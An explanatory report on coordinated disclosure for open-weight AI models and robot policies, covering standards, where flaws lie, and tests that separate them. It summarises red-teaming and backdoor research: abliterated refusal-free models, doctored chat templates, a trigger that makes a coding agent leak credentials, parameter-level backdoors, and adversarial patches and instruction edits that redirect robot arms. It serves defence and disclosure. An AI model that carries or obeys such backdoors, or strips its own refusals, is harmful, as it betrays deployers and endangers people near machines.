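# Responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities in open-weight AI models and robot policies

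## How coordinated disclosure works and what open release changes

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a security weakness that an outsider finds in a product. The finder privately tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and publishes on an agreed or announced date. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report faults in AI systems, traces the practice back about three decades in software. The US Food and Drug Administration has since taken it up in its guidance on medical devices, as has the European Union in its rules for critical infrastructure and software manufacturers.

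Coordinated disclosure relies on the maker being able to get a fix to everyone who uses the product. The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot count on this. It has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run, copy and modify the model, and the developer has no control over the copies. A robot policy is a learned program that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions, so a failure may also cause a heavy machine to move in unintended ways.

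### Between telling everyone and telling no one

Much of the vocabulary of coordinated disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed vulnerability reports between finders and makers since 1988. A third party that does this is called a coordinator. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the options for anyone who knows of a weakness.

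Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working exploit code, and sometimes without warning the vendor. Supporters argue that this lets customers see the full impact, demand action and protect themselves, and lets other researchers reproduce the result. However, it also gives attackers the same information at the same time.

Under a policy of no disclosure, the finder or the vendor keeps everything secret, hoping that nobody malicious finds the same vulnerability. CERT/CC acknowledges that data on the outcomes are hard to find because the cases stay hidden. In private disclosure, the vendor fixes the problem and tells only its customers. This can satisfy a finder if the vendor can reach every customer, but CERT/CC considers it often impractical for widely deployed or open-source software. There is no customer list for a model that strangers have downloaded and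 re-uploaded.

CERT/CC cites a 2006 empirical study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang for the view that neither complete secrecy nor immediate publicity is socially optimal, and presents coordinated disclosure as a balance between them. The vulnerability is kept secret for a period, called the embargo, so that the vendor can prepare a remedy, and is then made public. The finder can also withhold the exploit code while telling users enough to protect themselves, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. Longpre and colleagues cite later research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. This evidence concerns software with a vendor who can patch it, so it applies to AI models only to the extent that they also have a vendor who can patch them.

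The rules for disclosure developed slowly. Christey and Wysopal proposed a "responsible" disclosure process in 2002, and many people still use that adjective. A US advisory council issued a framework in 2004. The first editions of the international standards were ISO/IEC (2013) and ISO/IEC (2014). In 2015 the US Department of Commerce convened researchers and vendors to look for voluntary principles, and in 2017 CERT/CC published a guide based on its own experience.

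### The sequence, from report to credit

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) names the roles in the process. The finder discovers the weakness, and the reporter, usually the same person, notifies the vendor. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The deployer runs it and has to install the remedy. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer.

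A case that goes well runs like this:

1. **Report.** The finder describes the product and version, what goes wrong and how to reproduce it, and sends this to the vendor or a coordinator.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report and opens a line to the finder.
3. **Reproduction.** The vendor checks that the problem is real, then ranks it against everything else waiting for attention.
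4. **Fix.** The vendor prepares and tests a patch, or a workaround if no patch is possible. The reporter confirms that it works.
5. **Publication.** The vendor, the finder and any coordinator issue advisories, often with a CVE, a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in a named product and version.
6. **Credit.** The advisory names the finder, if the finder wants that.

CERT/CC adds a deployment stage after publication, when deployers install the remedy. This stage is easy to overlook because the finder and the vendor have finished their visible work by then, but a patch doesn't protect anyone until deployers install it.

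Two international standards cover the vendor's side. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers receiving reports from outside and telling users about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers how the vendor investigates and fixes the problem between those steps. A technical report (ISO/IEC, 2022) extends both standards to cases involving several vendors.

Both standards currently address vendors, but both are under revision. The working draft of ISO/IEC 30111 addresses "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities", and the revision of 29147 that ISO/IEC registered in October 2025 covers anyone who practises disclosure. The new wording fits a site that hosts other people's models, or a hobbyist who publishes a modified one, far better than "vendor" does.

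### Flaw, vulnerability, incident, hazard

People who report problems in AI systems come from several professions and use the same words to mean different things. Longpre and colleagues define four terms, which the table illustrates with an imaginary warehouse robot.

| Term | Definition | The imaginary robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The arm exceeds its speed limit when an instruction has unusual wording |
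| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | The arm can do this while people work within its reach |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word for threats to software | Someone with access to the instruction channel can make the arm speed up on purpose |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | The arm hits a worker |

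"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms, covering problems with or without an attacker, and before or after any harm. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" share the same core definition and differ mainly in who uses them, so a robot maker's safety engineers and its security team could file the same defect under different names. In practice, "vulnerability" usually means a flaw that an attacker can exploit. CERT/CC informally describes it as an exploitable feature that lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't.

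*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Reporters and developers can then use the developer's documentation to argue over whether a behaviour is a flaw. But if a developer documents little, or lists a dangerous behaviour as a known limitation, there is less to report. Cattell and colleagues recognise the first problem and ask for fuller documentation. The broader definition handles both problems better because a policy can be implicit, such as the expectation that a robot arm should not hit people.

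The paper by Cattell and colleagues is more useful on why model flaws are hard to report. A conventional software bug is usually either present or absent, but models routinely make mistakes and lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. In the paper's example of a spam filter, the vendor learns almost nothing from a report that the filter missed one email, and even thousands of misses may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is useful to the vendor.

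The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A method that works most of the time is much stronger evidence than a single odd answer. Less evidence is needed when the stakes are higher, and Cattell and colleagues allow for failures so serious that one occurrence is enough. Repair is also harder, because it may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for.

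### What the developer releases, and where it goes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that encode what it learned in training. With a hosted or "closed" model, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and users send requests to it. With an open-weight model, users can have their own copy of the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that open-weight differs from open source, which refers to published source code, though some models are both.

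The developer usually uploads the weights to a hosting site, the best known being Hugging Face. Other people download them and make derivatives by training the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or repackaging it. Many upload the result. Deployers then pick a version and build it into a service, a workplace tool or a machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of many such stages, often across several jurisdictions. A single participant can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). The length of the chain also makes it harder to say who is accountable.

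Some derivatives are made specifically to remove safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for models modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Developers can release the weights with separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues say these are trivial for users to switch off.

Robot policies can spread in the same way. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands, and developers often build one from an existing vision or language model. A laboratory may publish a policy, another group may fine-tune it for a different robot arm, and an integrator may install that version in a factory. By then the deployer may not know which model the policy started from, and the original developer may never have heard of the factory.

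CERT/CC faced an early form of this problem when it issued a public note warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, are vulnerable to inputs that force a wrong answer. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes the difficulty of deciding whom to tell, since the researchers who defined the algorithm had not deployed it and nobody had a list of the products that used it. An open-weight model is an easier case because it has a known first developer, but telling that developer is only the first step in disclosure.

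### Two releases from one company

Casper and colleagues illustrate the central difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After release, outside evaluation found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users did not have to install anything. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI could not reverse that release. If someone found a serious flaw, the company could publish a corrected version, remove the old one from its own page and ask people to switch. Removing the old version would make it harder to get, but nobody could reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

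The two cases differ in the power to act on a flaw, which follows from the form of release. They illustrate this difference but are not a controlled comparison, since Casper and colleagues do not report that OpenAI tried and failed to recall gpt-oss-120b over a flaw.

CERT/CC observes that online services can often patch most customers quickly, that traditional software takes longer because deployers must act, and that some connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement. Fixing open weights is slower still. A connected camera with bad firmware still runs the firmware of a single maker. The maker of a derivative model usually has to repeat their own training on the corrected version, test it again and persuade their users to switch, and has no obligation to do any of this. CERT/CC recalls causing controversy in 2004 by advising people to "use a different browser", but the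 developer of released weights can do little more than advise people to use a different version.

Open release has one real advantage for disclosure. Cattell and colleagues point out that once a company repairs a hosted model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem. Old open weights stay available, so anyone, including attackers, can check a finder's claim years later.

Companies disagree about whether open release helps security overall. In a July 2026 letter, CBS News reports, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, said that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The letter's claim about discovery is well supported, since outsiders can inspect and test an open model directly. Its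 claim about remediation is weaker. When the security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it alerted Moonshot and told CBS News that it had heard nothing back. One unanswered report is little evidence about open-weight developers in general, but even a prompt reply and a corrected model would not have changed the existing copies.

### The finder's decisions

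CERT/CC puts one decision before all others: whether to start the process at all. Doing nothing can be reasonable, for instance when the product has reached the end of its life, though a withdrawn model may live on in its derivatives. A finder who goes ahead has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Where is the flaw: in the weights, the model files, the software that serves the model, or the system around it?
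2. What test would establish it without hurting anyone, and for a robot, is simulation enough?
3. Does the law allow that test, and what does it require of the maker?
4. Who should receive the report?
5. Does secrecy protect anyone when the weights are already public?
6. If it does, how long should the embargo last?
7. Which details should the finder publish, and which should stay back?

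## Locating the flaw: weights, model files, serving software or the whole system

A finder usually first sees a flaw as bad behaviour, such as a model answering a request it should refuse or a coding agent running a command nobody asked for. The cause may lie in the weights, in a file that comes with them, in the program that runs the model, or in the way a product combines them. Different people maintain each part, so a finder who blames the wrong one will report to someone who can't fix the problem.

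The table divides an open-weight system into five layers. The hash in the second row is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the hash.

| Layer | Who can repair it | Does a version number identify it? | Does a CVE fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour in the original weights | The original developer, by releasing a retrained model; deployers can add filters in the meantime | Yes for the original release, but derivatives may carry the behaviour under other names | Disputed; the case is weak unless the behaviour breaks a security property |
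| A tampered copy | The uploader or hosting site can remove it; deployers can go back to the official weights | No; the copy may have the same name and version as the original, so only a hash identifies it | Poorly, because the genuine model has no defect |
| The file format or chat template | The format's maintainers, or whoever packaged the file | Yes for the format; often no for a template inside one file | Sometimes; it suits a format that lets files run hidden code better than one doctored template |
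| The software that loads and serves the model | The software's maintainers; deployers must install the update | Yes | Well |
| The finished product or robot | The product maker or integrator | Usually, if the maker records which model and settings each version contains | Well if an attacker can breach security; poorly for a safety fault with no attacker |

The last column uses the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024. It covers any problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme's rules may have changed since, so a finder should check them before requesting a CVE identifier.

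A CVE must also name a product. The US National Vulnerability Database lists each entry under a standard product name so that organisations can check whether they run the affected product. This works well for serving software. Cattell and colleagues point to CVEs for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much AI software relies on. The flaw in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, belongs in the same layer. If the flaw is in a tampered copy of a model, the lookup would wrongly implicate everyone who runs the genuine one.

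Early cases involving the models themselves set little precedent. A 2019 CVE covered a Proofpoint email filter whose scores helped outsiders build a copycat model. That year, the security firm Skylight Cyber also found a way past Cylance's malware detector, which led to a public CERT note but no CVE. A 2023 CVE covered an attack through a language model that let the attacker run code remotely. The last case is the easiest to classify because remote code execution is a familiar software harm, whatever role a model plays.

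### What else a model file can contain

Some downloaded models include code that the user has to run, as well as weights. Loading a file in Pickle, a common format, can also run arbitrary code. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites a warning from security researchers at F5 Labs that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files this way, and that a hosting site's scans do not guarantee safety.

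A less obvious risk is the chat template, a set of formatting rules that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, marking who is speaking and adding any standing instructions. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights, so someone can change the instructions without changing the weights.

*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar Security, an AI security firm, and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested doctored templates on 18 models from seven families, using about 72,000 queries. When a chosen trigger appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no change from normal behaviour. The doctored files passed every automated scan that Hugging Face applied.

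Retraining the model would not repair such a file. Its packager has to replace the template, or the deployer can get the original from the developer. Fogel does not say how many doctored templates are in circulation, so the tests show that the method works across many models but not that attackers use it.

### A jailbreak and two backdoors

If a jailbreak works in most attempts on the official weights, with the developer's own template and in more than one serving program, the flaw is learned behaviour. Only the original developer can train it out of the next official release. The version number identifies the affected release, but derivatives may have inherited the weakness, lost it or become more vulnerable, so the finder has to test the important ones separately. A CVE is hard to justify if the jailbreak only produces text that the model should have refused to write.

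If the finder used a compressed copy, the jailbreak may be a result of the compression and not affect the official weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, reported by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance.

A deliberate change to a copy of a model raises different problems. The security company ProjectDiscovery made a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports that the model handed over a project's credentials when the backdoor's trigger appeared. The trigger worked in all 50 trials, and the model chose the right action in all 50 ordinary tasks. The work cost less than $50.

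Alibaba can't repair this copy, and retraining the official model wouldn't help people who had downloaded the altered one. The hosting site could remove the altered copy, and deployers could replace it. The theft also depended on the product layer, where a coding agent could read credentials and send them out. A deployer could reduce the damage by limiting the agent's permissions or network access, even without knowing about the backdoor.

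The title refers to "abliterated" (refusal-free) models because ProjectDiscovery considers them the most popular reason to download altered weights without checking them. ProjectDiscovery planted this backdoor itself, so the experiment shows how cheap an attack can be, but not how many abliterated models contain a backdoor.

The other backdoor study, *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), is by the same two organisations that tested chat templates. It examines a memory component, found in some newer models, that looks up stored values and feeds them into the model's calculations. The researchers changed 32.8 million of the 176 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019%, all of them in this component. Help Net Security links the rounded figure of 0.02% to a smaller controlled experiment, but in the paper it refers to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

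The study mainly measured attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model answered with harmful content. It used held-out requests from two public collections and trained a separate backdoored model for each collection.

| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
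| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The original model's low rates, in the second row of results, show that the change to the weights caused most of the effect. Without that comparison, a reader could suspect that the trigger was an ordinary jailbreak that worked on any copy of the model. Another language model judged the outputs, and a human reviewer who checked all 165 triggered outputs disagreed with it only twice.

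BadEngram belongs in the tampered-copy row because it assumes an attacker who alters a model and redistributes it. The new architecture still matters when checking for tampering. The attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left both the main network and the table of stored values unchanged, so a tool that checks only one of them would find nothing wrong. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares the relevant files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one, but it would also accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

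### Tests that separate the layers

The easiest test is to compare the hashes of the finder's files with those the developer publishes. If the hashes match, nobody has changed those files since publication, although the developer's own training could still have introduced a backdoor. The comparison must cover the weights, the template and any accompanying code. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend establishing where a model came from before studying its behaviour. In their words, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

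A mismatch is harder to interpret because every legitimate derivative also has a different hash from its parent, so the finder has to examine what changed. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious changes, but reliable detection required a comparison with the unmodified weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's threat researchers add that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes in a few places. Checking for that pattern probably would not expose ProjectDiscovery's copy, which ProjectDiscovery made by fine-tuning.

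Microsoft has also built a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger in advance. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output and cannot catch every kind. A warning is a reason to investigate, but a model may still contain a backdoor if the scanner finds nothing.

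The next step is to rerun the same inputs on the official weights, with the template, settings and serving software unchanged. If the problem disappears, the copy is the likely cause. If it remains, the cause may lie in the original weights or in something both runs shared. The finder can then test the template by replacing it with the developer's original while keeping the weights fixed.

Running the same model file in a second serving program tests whether the serving software is at fault. A failure in only one program points to that program or its settings, while a failure in both rules out the serving software but does not prove that the weights are at fault. Fogel found that the effect of doctored templates varied by less than 5% across four serving programs, because the template came with the model file.

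Repetition matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A seed is the number that starts this random process, and running a test with several seeds shows whether a result was a fluke. Even 50 successes in 50 independent trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 93%, so a finder should report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

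Training has its own random seeds, which matter when a researcher makes claims about a type of attack rather than one file. ProjectDiscovery trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds at the lowest dose of poisoned data, and the trigger worked in 75 to 98% of trials. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Fogel and colleagues report a margin of 4.7 percentage points around the HarmBench result, which accounts for the choice of test requests but not for variation between training runs. When they trained the model with a different trigger, the success rate was 67.0% instead of 47.8%. The evidence that the attack works is strong, but its exact success rate is much less certain.

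Some flaws appear only in the finished system. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split a backdoor in an image classifier between the model and the chip that ran it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that the simplest version misclassified every triggered image on the malicious chip. The altered model alone did so less than 1% of the time, and two tools for detecting tampered models found nothing. A tester who reran that model on an ordinary computer would no longer have seen the problem and could have dismissed it. This is especially relevant to cars and other machines that run models on custom chips.

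### Whether undesired behaviour counts as a vulnerability

The developer may refuse to call the behaviour a vulnerability even when everyone agrees that it comes from the original weights. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for problems that the usual security process handles badly. Under this process, each model is judged against its model card, the document in which its developer describes its uses and limits. The developer would state the model's intended purpose there, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, including known problems that the developer does not plan to fix.

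The finder would submit sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The vendor would check the samples and decide whether they show a violation. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the vendor for private data to test whether the samples were misleading. Accepted samples would become automatic tests for later versions, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. Cattell and colleagues also want the card to expand when many people adopt a use the developer did not plan for.

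Parts of this are difficult to apply to open weights. Developers can track how people use a hosted model, but they see only a fraction of the use of downloaded weights, so they would struggle to tell when a new use had become common. Derivative models also have their own model cards, or none. If the maker of an abliterated model states on the card that the model should never refuse, answering a harmful request complies with the card.

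A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested much of the proposal on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single example of a known type of failure without evidence that it was systematic.

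The organisers changed the rules during the first day. They began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a wider failure, then stopped paying the smaller sum for jailbreaks because participants could produce them in bulk. Both the early rejections and the later change frustrated one security engineer, who still produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total. This suggests finders can learn to meet a higher standard if someone explains it, although the judges were in the same room and could give individual advice, which few developers can offer.

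The trial also shows how easily people can attribute a flaw to the wrong layer. While handling the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard objected to a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports directly or indirectly reflected it. Participants could not see this, so they had no reason to suspect it. Part of the problem lay in the finished-system layer, and the organisers could have changed the connection without retraining either model.

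Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although its model card implied that it suited all common uses. The organisers then changed the card to exclude legal advice. This warns people who read the card, but the weights are unchanged. The trial did not test the independent panel, because representatives of OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports.

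The opposing position is that only a violated security property should count as a vulnerability. The CVE definition takes this approach, and so did Microsoft's AI bounty programme as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024. The programme excluded prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the input redirect a model, unless the attack reached other users' privileged information. Under this rule, reporters and vendors can check whether data leaked or an attacker gained control without arguing over what a model card meant. The rule also keeps a vulnerability database from filling with mistakes that everyone expects models to make.

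However, the rule leaves out serious harms that involve no attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two cases in which lawyers filed court documents with citations that language models had invented. A robot arm that swings at a worker after an innocently worded instruction might also fall outside the rule. Both kinds of failure could count as flaws under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, unless the model card listed the behaviour as a known limitation.

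Much of the disagreement is about what a label is for. A CVE alerts deployers to a security problem in a particular product, so it makes sense to reserve CVEs for cases where a named component breaks a security property. But failing to qualify for a CVE is a poor reason to reject a report. Whether a weakness qualifies can also depend on the product. For example, prompt injection may be harmless in a basic chatbot but become a vulnerability when a product gives the model access to email. The CVE should then name the product that granted the access, and the model's developer should receive a separate flaw report about the underlying behaviour.

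## Testing a robot policy: what simulation can show and when hardware is needed

Each trial of a robot policy on a real arm may break something or hurt someone, whereas rerunning a jailbreak on a laptop produces harmful text at worst. Testers therefore usually start in simulation, where a program models the arm, the objects and the cameras, and the policy controls the modelled arm. Nobody can get hurt, thousands of trials need little more than computer time, and anyone with the same weights and simulator can repeat the test. This repeatability matters for disclosure because the developer can check the result without owning the finder's robot.

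Physical testing is slower than simulation. Real-robot studies usually run tens of trials per condition, according to *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026). But a simulated policy can fail for reasons that would never arise on a real robot, and the simulator cannot show some of the failures that happen on hardware. Before reporting a flaw, the finder has to work out which claim the evidence supports.

### How LIBERO scores a policy

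All five attack studies in this section use LIBERO, a public simulated benchmark for robot arms. It has four groups of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Testers commonly run every task 50 times, which makes 500 trials per group. A trial succeeds if the robot gets the objects to the places named in the instruction, such as the soup into the basket, before time runs out.

Attack papers usually report the share of trials in which the robot failed its task, and some call this the attack success rate. Under that definition, a trial the robot would have failed without the attack still counts as a success for the attacker. An arm that stands still scores the same as one that swings wildly, so a robot can have a failure rate of 100% without doing anything dangerous.

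A policy can also score well on LIBERO and still be fragile. Hickok cites studies in which policies that scored above 90% fell below 30%, or to zero, after modest changes to the test. In another study, researchers replaced the written instruction with a code for the task and nearly matched the best published results, so a policy may score well without being able to interpret written instructions. If small changes can break a policy, the finder has to show that an attack does more than an ordinary change would.

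### What the simulator leaves out

**Cameras and lighting.** In simulation, researchers typically attack a policy by pasting a patch, a small square image, directly into the camera picture. A real attacker has to print the patch and put it where the robot can see it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists what can then go wrong: printing artefacts, changes in lighting, the camera's perspective and imprecise placement. A second camera adds another difficulty, because a single sticker on a real table would have to work in both views at once. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that use both a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, but gave each camera its own patch because the researchers could not match the two views of a single patch in real time.

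**Contact.** *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) lists centre of mass, inertia and friction among the properties that are hard to capture in simulation. Every object in Hickok's simulator is rigid, whereas cables, plastic bags and hands deform.

Hickok notes that simulated tests of robots controlled by language-model agents commonly pause the simulated world while the model computes. In the real world, objects such as a sliding cup keep moving during that delay.

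Many industrial arms have a separate safety controller that can slow or stop the arm whatever the policy commands. A simulation without one may show a violent swing that the real arm would cut short. However, a speed limit is little help if the policy slowly puts a hot pan on the wrong surface.

LIBERO scores a policy on what happens to the objects in the task, so it does not measure whether the arm would have hit someone standing nearby.

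Real robots also differ from one another. Hickok cites reports of motor offsets that varied between arms of the same design, a misaligned camera, and test objects that wore down during the experiment. A result from one arm may therefore not hold for another.

### Simulated attacks and the two controls they need

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) provided the starting point for this work. It describes attacks on OpenVLA, an open-weight vision-language-action model, using patches placed where they would not cover the robot or the objects. Some patches were optimised to move the policy's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, and others to push it towards a chosen action, such as not moving. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of trials with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and up to 100% with an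 optimised patch.

This was a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker used the model's weights. Anyone can do this once a developer has published them. Later studies reduced what the attacker needs:

- Xu and colleagues used only the encoders, the parts of the model that turn the picture and the instruction into numbers.
- Han and colleagues also built a black-box version that sees only the actions the policy chooses. By default it queries the policy about 205,000 times to make one patch.
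- A different Wang led the third study. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assumed an attacker who sees only the first moments of a task and then has to leave the patch unchanged. This attacker still uses some information from inside the model.

The table gives average failure rates for OpenVLA across the four LIBERO groups. All of these results are simulation-only.

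| Study | No patch | Patch with no attack in it | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 23.5% | 28.3% (random noise) | Up to 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | 25.3% | 46.7% (random noise) | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, white-box | 23.5% | 39.5% (ordinary image) | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, black-box | 23.5% | 39.5% (ordinary image) | 86.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026, attacker sees 30 frames | Not reported | Not reported | 81.0% |

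The first two columns of results are controls, and a report should include both. The test with no patch shows how often the policy ordinarily fails, and the test with a harmless patch shows how much more often it fails when something unfamiliar is in view. In the white-box results from Han and colleagues, ordinary failures account for 23.5 points of the 100% failure rate, the presence of any patch adds 16 points, and the patch's optimised content adds the remaining 60.5. The attack is still serious, but reporting only the 100% figure would greatly overstate its effect.

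For a weaker attack, comparing against the harmless patch can reverse the conclusion. Han and colleagues adapted one of the 2024 attacks to work without the weights, and the policy failed 42.3% of trials. That is nearly double the 23.5% failure rate with no patch, but only 2.8 percentage points above the 39.5% rate with the harmless patch. In two of the four groups, the robot failed less often under the attack than with the harmless patch.

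Both controls should be run on the same set-up as the attack. Han and colleagues report no-patch rates that match those of the 2024 study to the decimal in all four groups, but do not say whether they reran these trials. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 76.5% for OpenVLA, which is the same result expressed as successes instead of failures. The three papers are probably using one measurement. If so, some of the 16-point effect of the harmless patch may be due to differences between two laboratories.

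The no-patch figure is probably about right, since Xu and colleagues got 25.3% from three runs with different seeds. The effect of a meaningless patch varies much more between studies. Xu and colleagues copied the 2024 study's noise patch, including its size, but the policy failed in 46.7% of trials, compared with 28.3% in the 2024 study. Placement may explain part of the gap, but a finder clearly cannot use another paper's result for this control.

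Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot took the action the attacker wanted, such as staying still. It did so in 82.0% of steps under the white-box attack, 67.3% under the black-box attack and 25.0% with no patch. They conclude that the optimised patch caused the freezing, and that just adding a patch was not enough. This comparison did not include the harmless patch, so it cannot rule out that any patch would have caused the freezing. The failure rates are better evidence for their conclusion.

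Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried to make the robot do a different task by changing a few characters of the written instruction, which still appeared to ask for the original task. They used a stricter definition of success, counting an attack as successful only if the robot failed the original task and achieved the attacker's chosen goal. They included only trials in which the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of these trials for seven of nine policies, including 91.8% for OpenVLA.

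A robot is unlikely to reach a particular wrong goal by accident, so these results are easier to interpret than a failure rate alone. Random typing errors of the same length would be the natural equivalent of a harmless patch. The study also found a repair that a deployer could add to the finished product without retraining. For one policy, replacing each instruction with the nearest command on an approved list cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 7.4%.

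The finder also has to name the exact model, because related policies can respond very differently. Xu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a derivative of OpenVLA that they tested with two cameras. Its average failure rate was 2.8% with no patch, 14.3% with random noise and 64.8% under attack. For π0, a separate two-camera policy, the rates were 14.7%, 19.4% and 46.1%. The extra camera may have helped, but the models differ in other ways too.

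### What happened on physical arms

The 2024 study and the one by Han and colleagues both label some result columns "physical", meaning that the researchers made the patch using a model trained on recordings of real robots. They tested the patch in the LIBERO simulator, so the 79.3% failure rate that Han and colleagues report for their black-box "physical" patches is a simulated result.

The 2024 study also tested the attack on a real arm, a Universal Robots UR10e. It reports an attack success rate above 43% in 100 trials across three tasks, well below the 100% reached in simulation. The main text does not give a failure rate without the patch, so a reader cannot tell how many of the failures the patch caused.

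The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest physical evidence. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and placed it facing the camera that guided a ROKAE industrial arm. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. For the first task, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 58 to 83% without the patch and 6 to 24% with it, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop.

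This test had no harmless printed patch for comparison. In simulation, a harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the study. If the effect carried over to the real arm, even the largest of these increases would explain less than half of the drop in success on either task. The attack probably caused most of the drop, though another 50 trials per task with an ordinary printed picture would have tested this directly.

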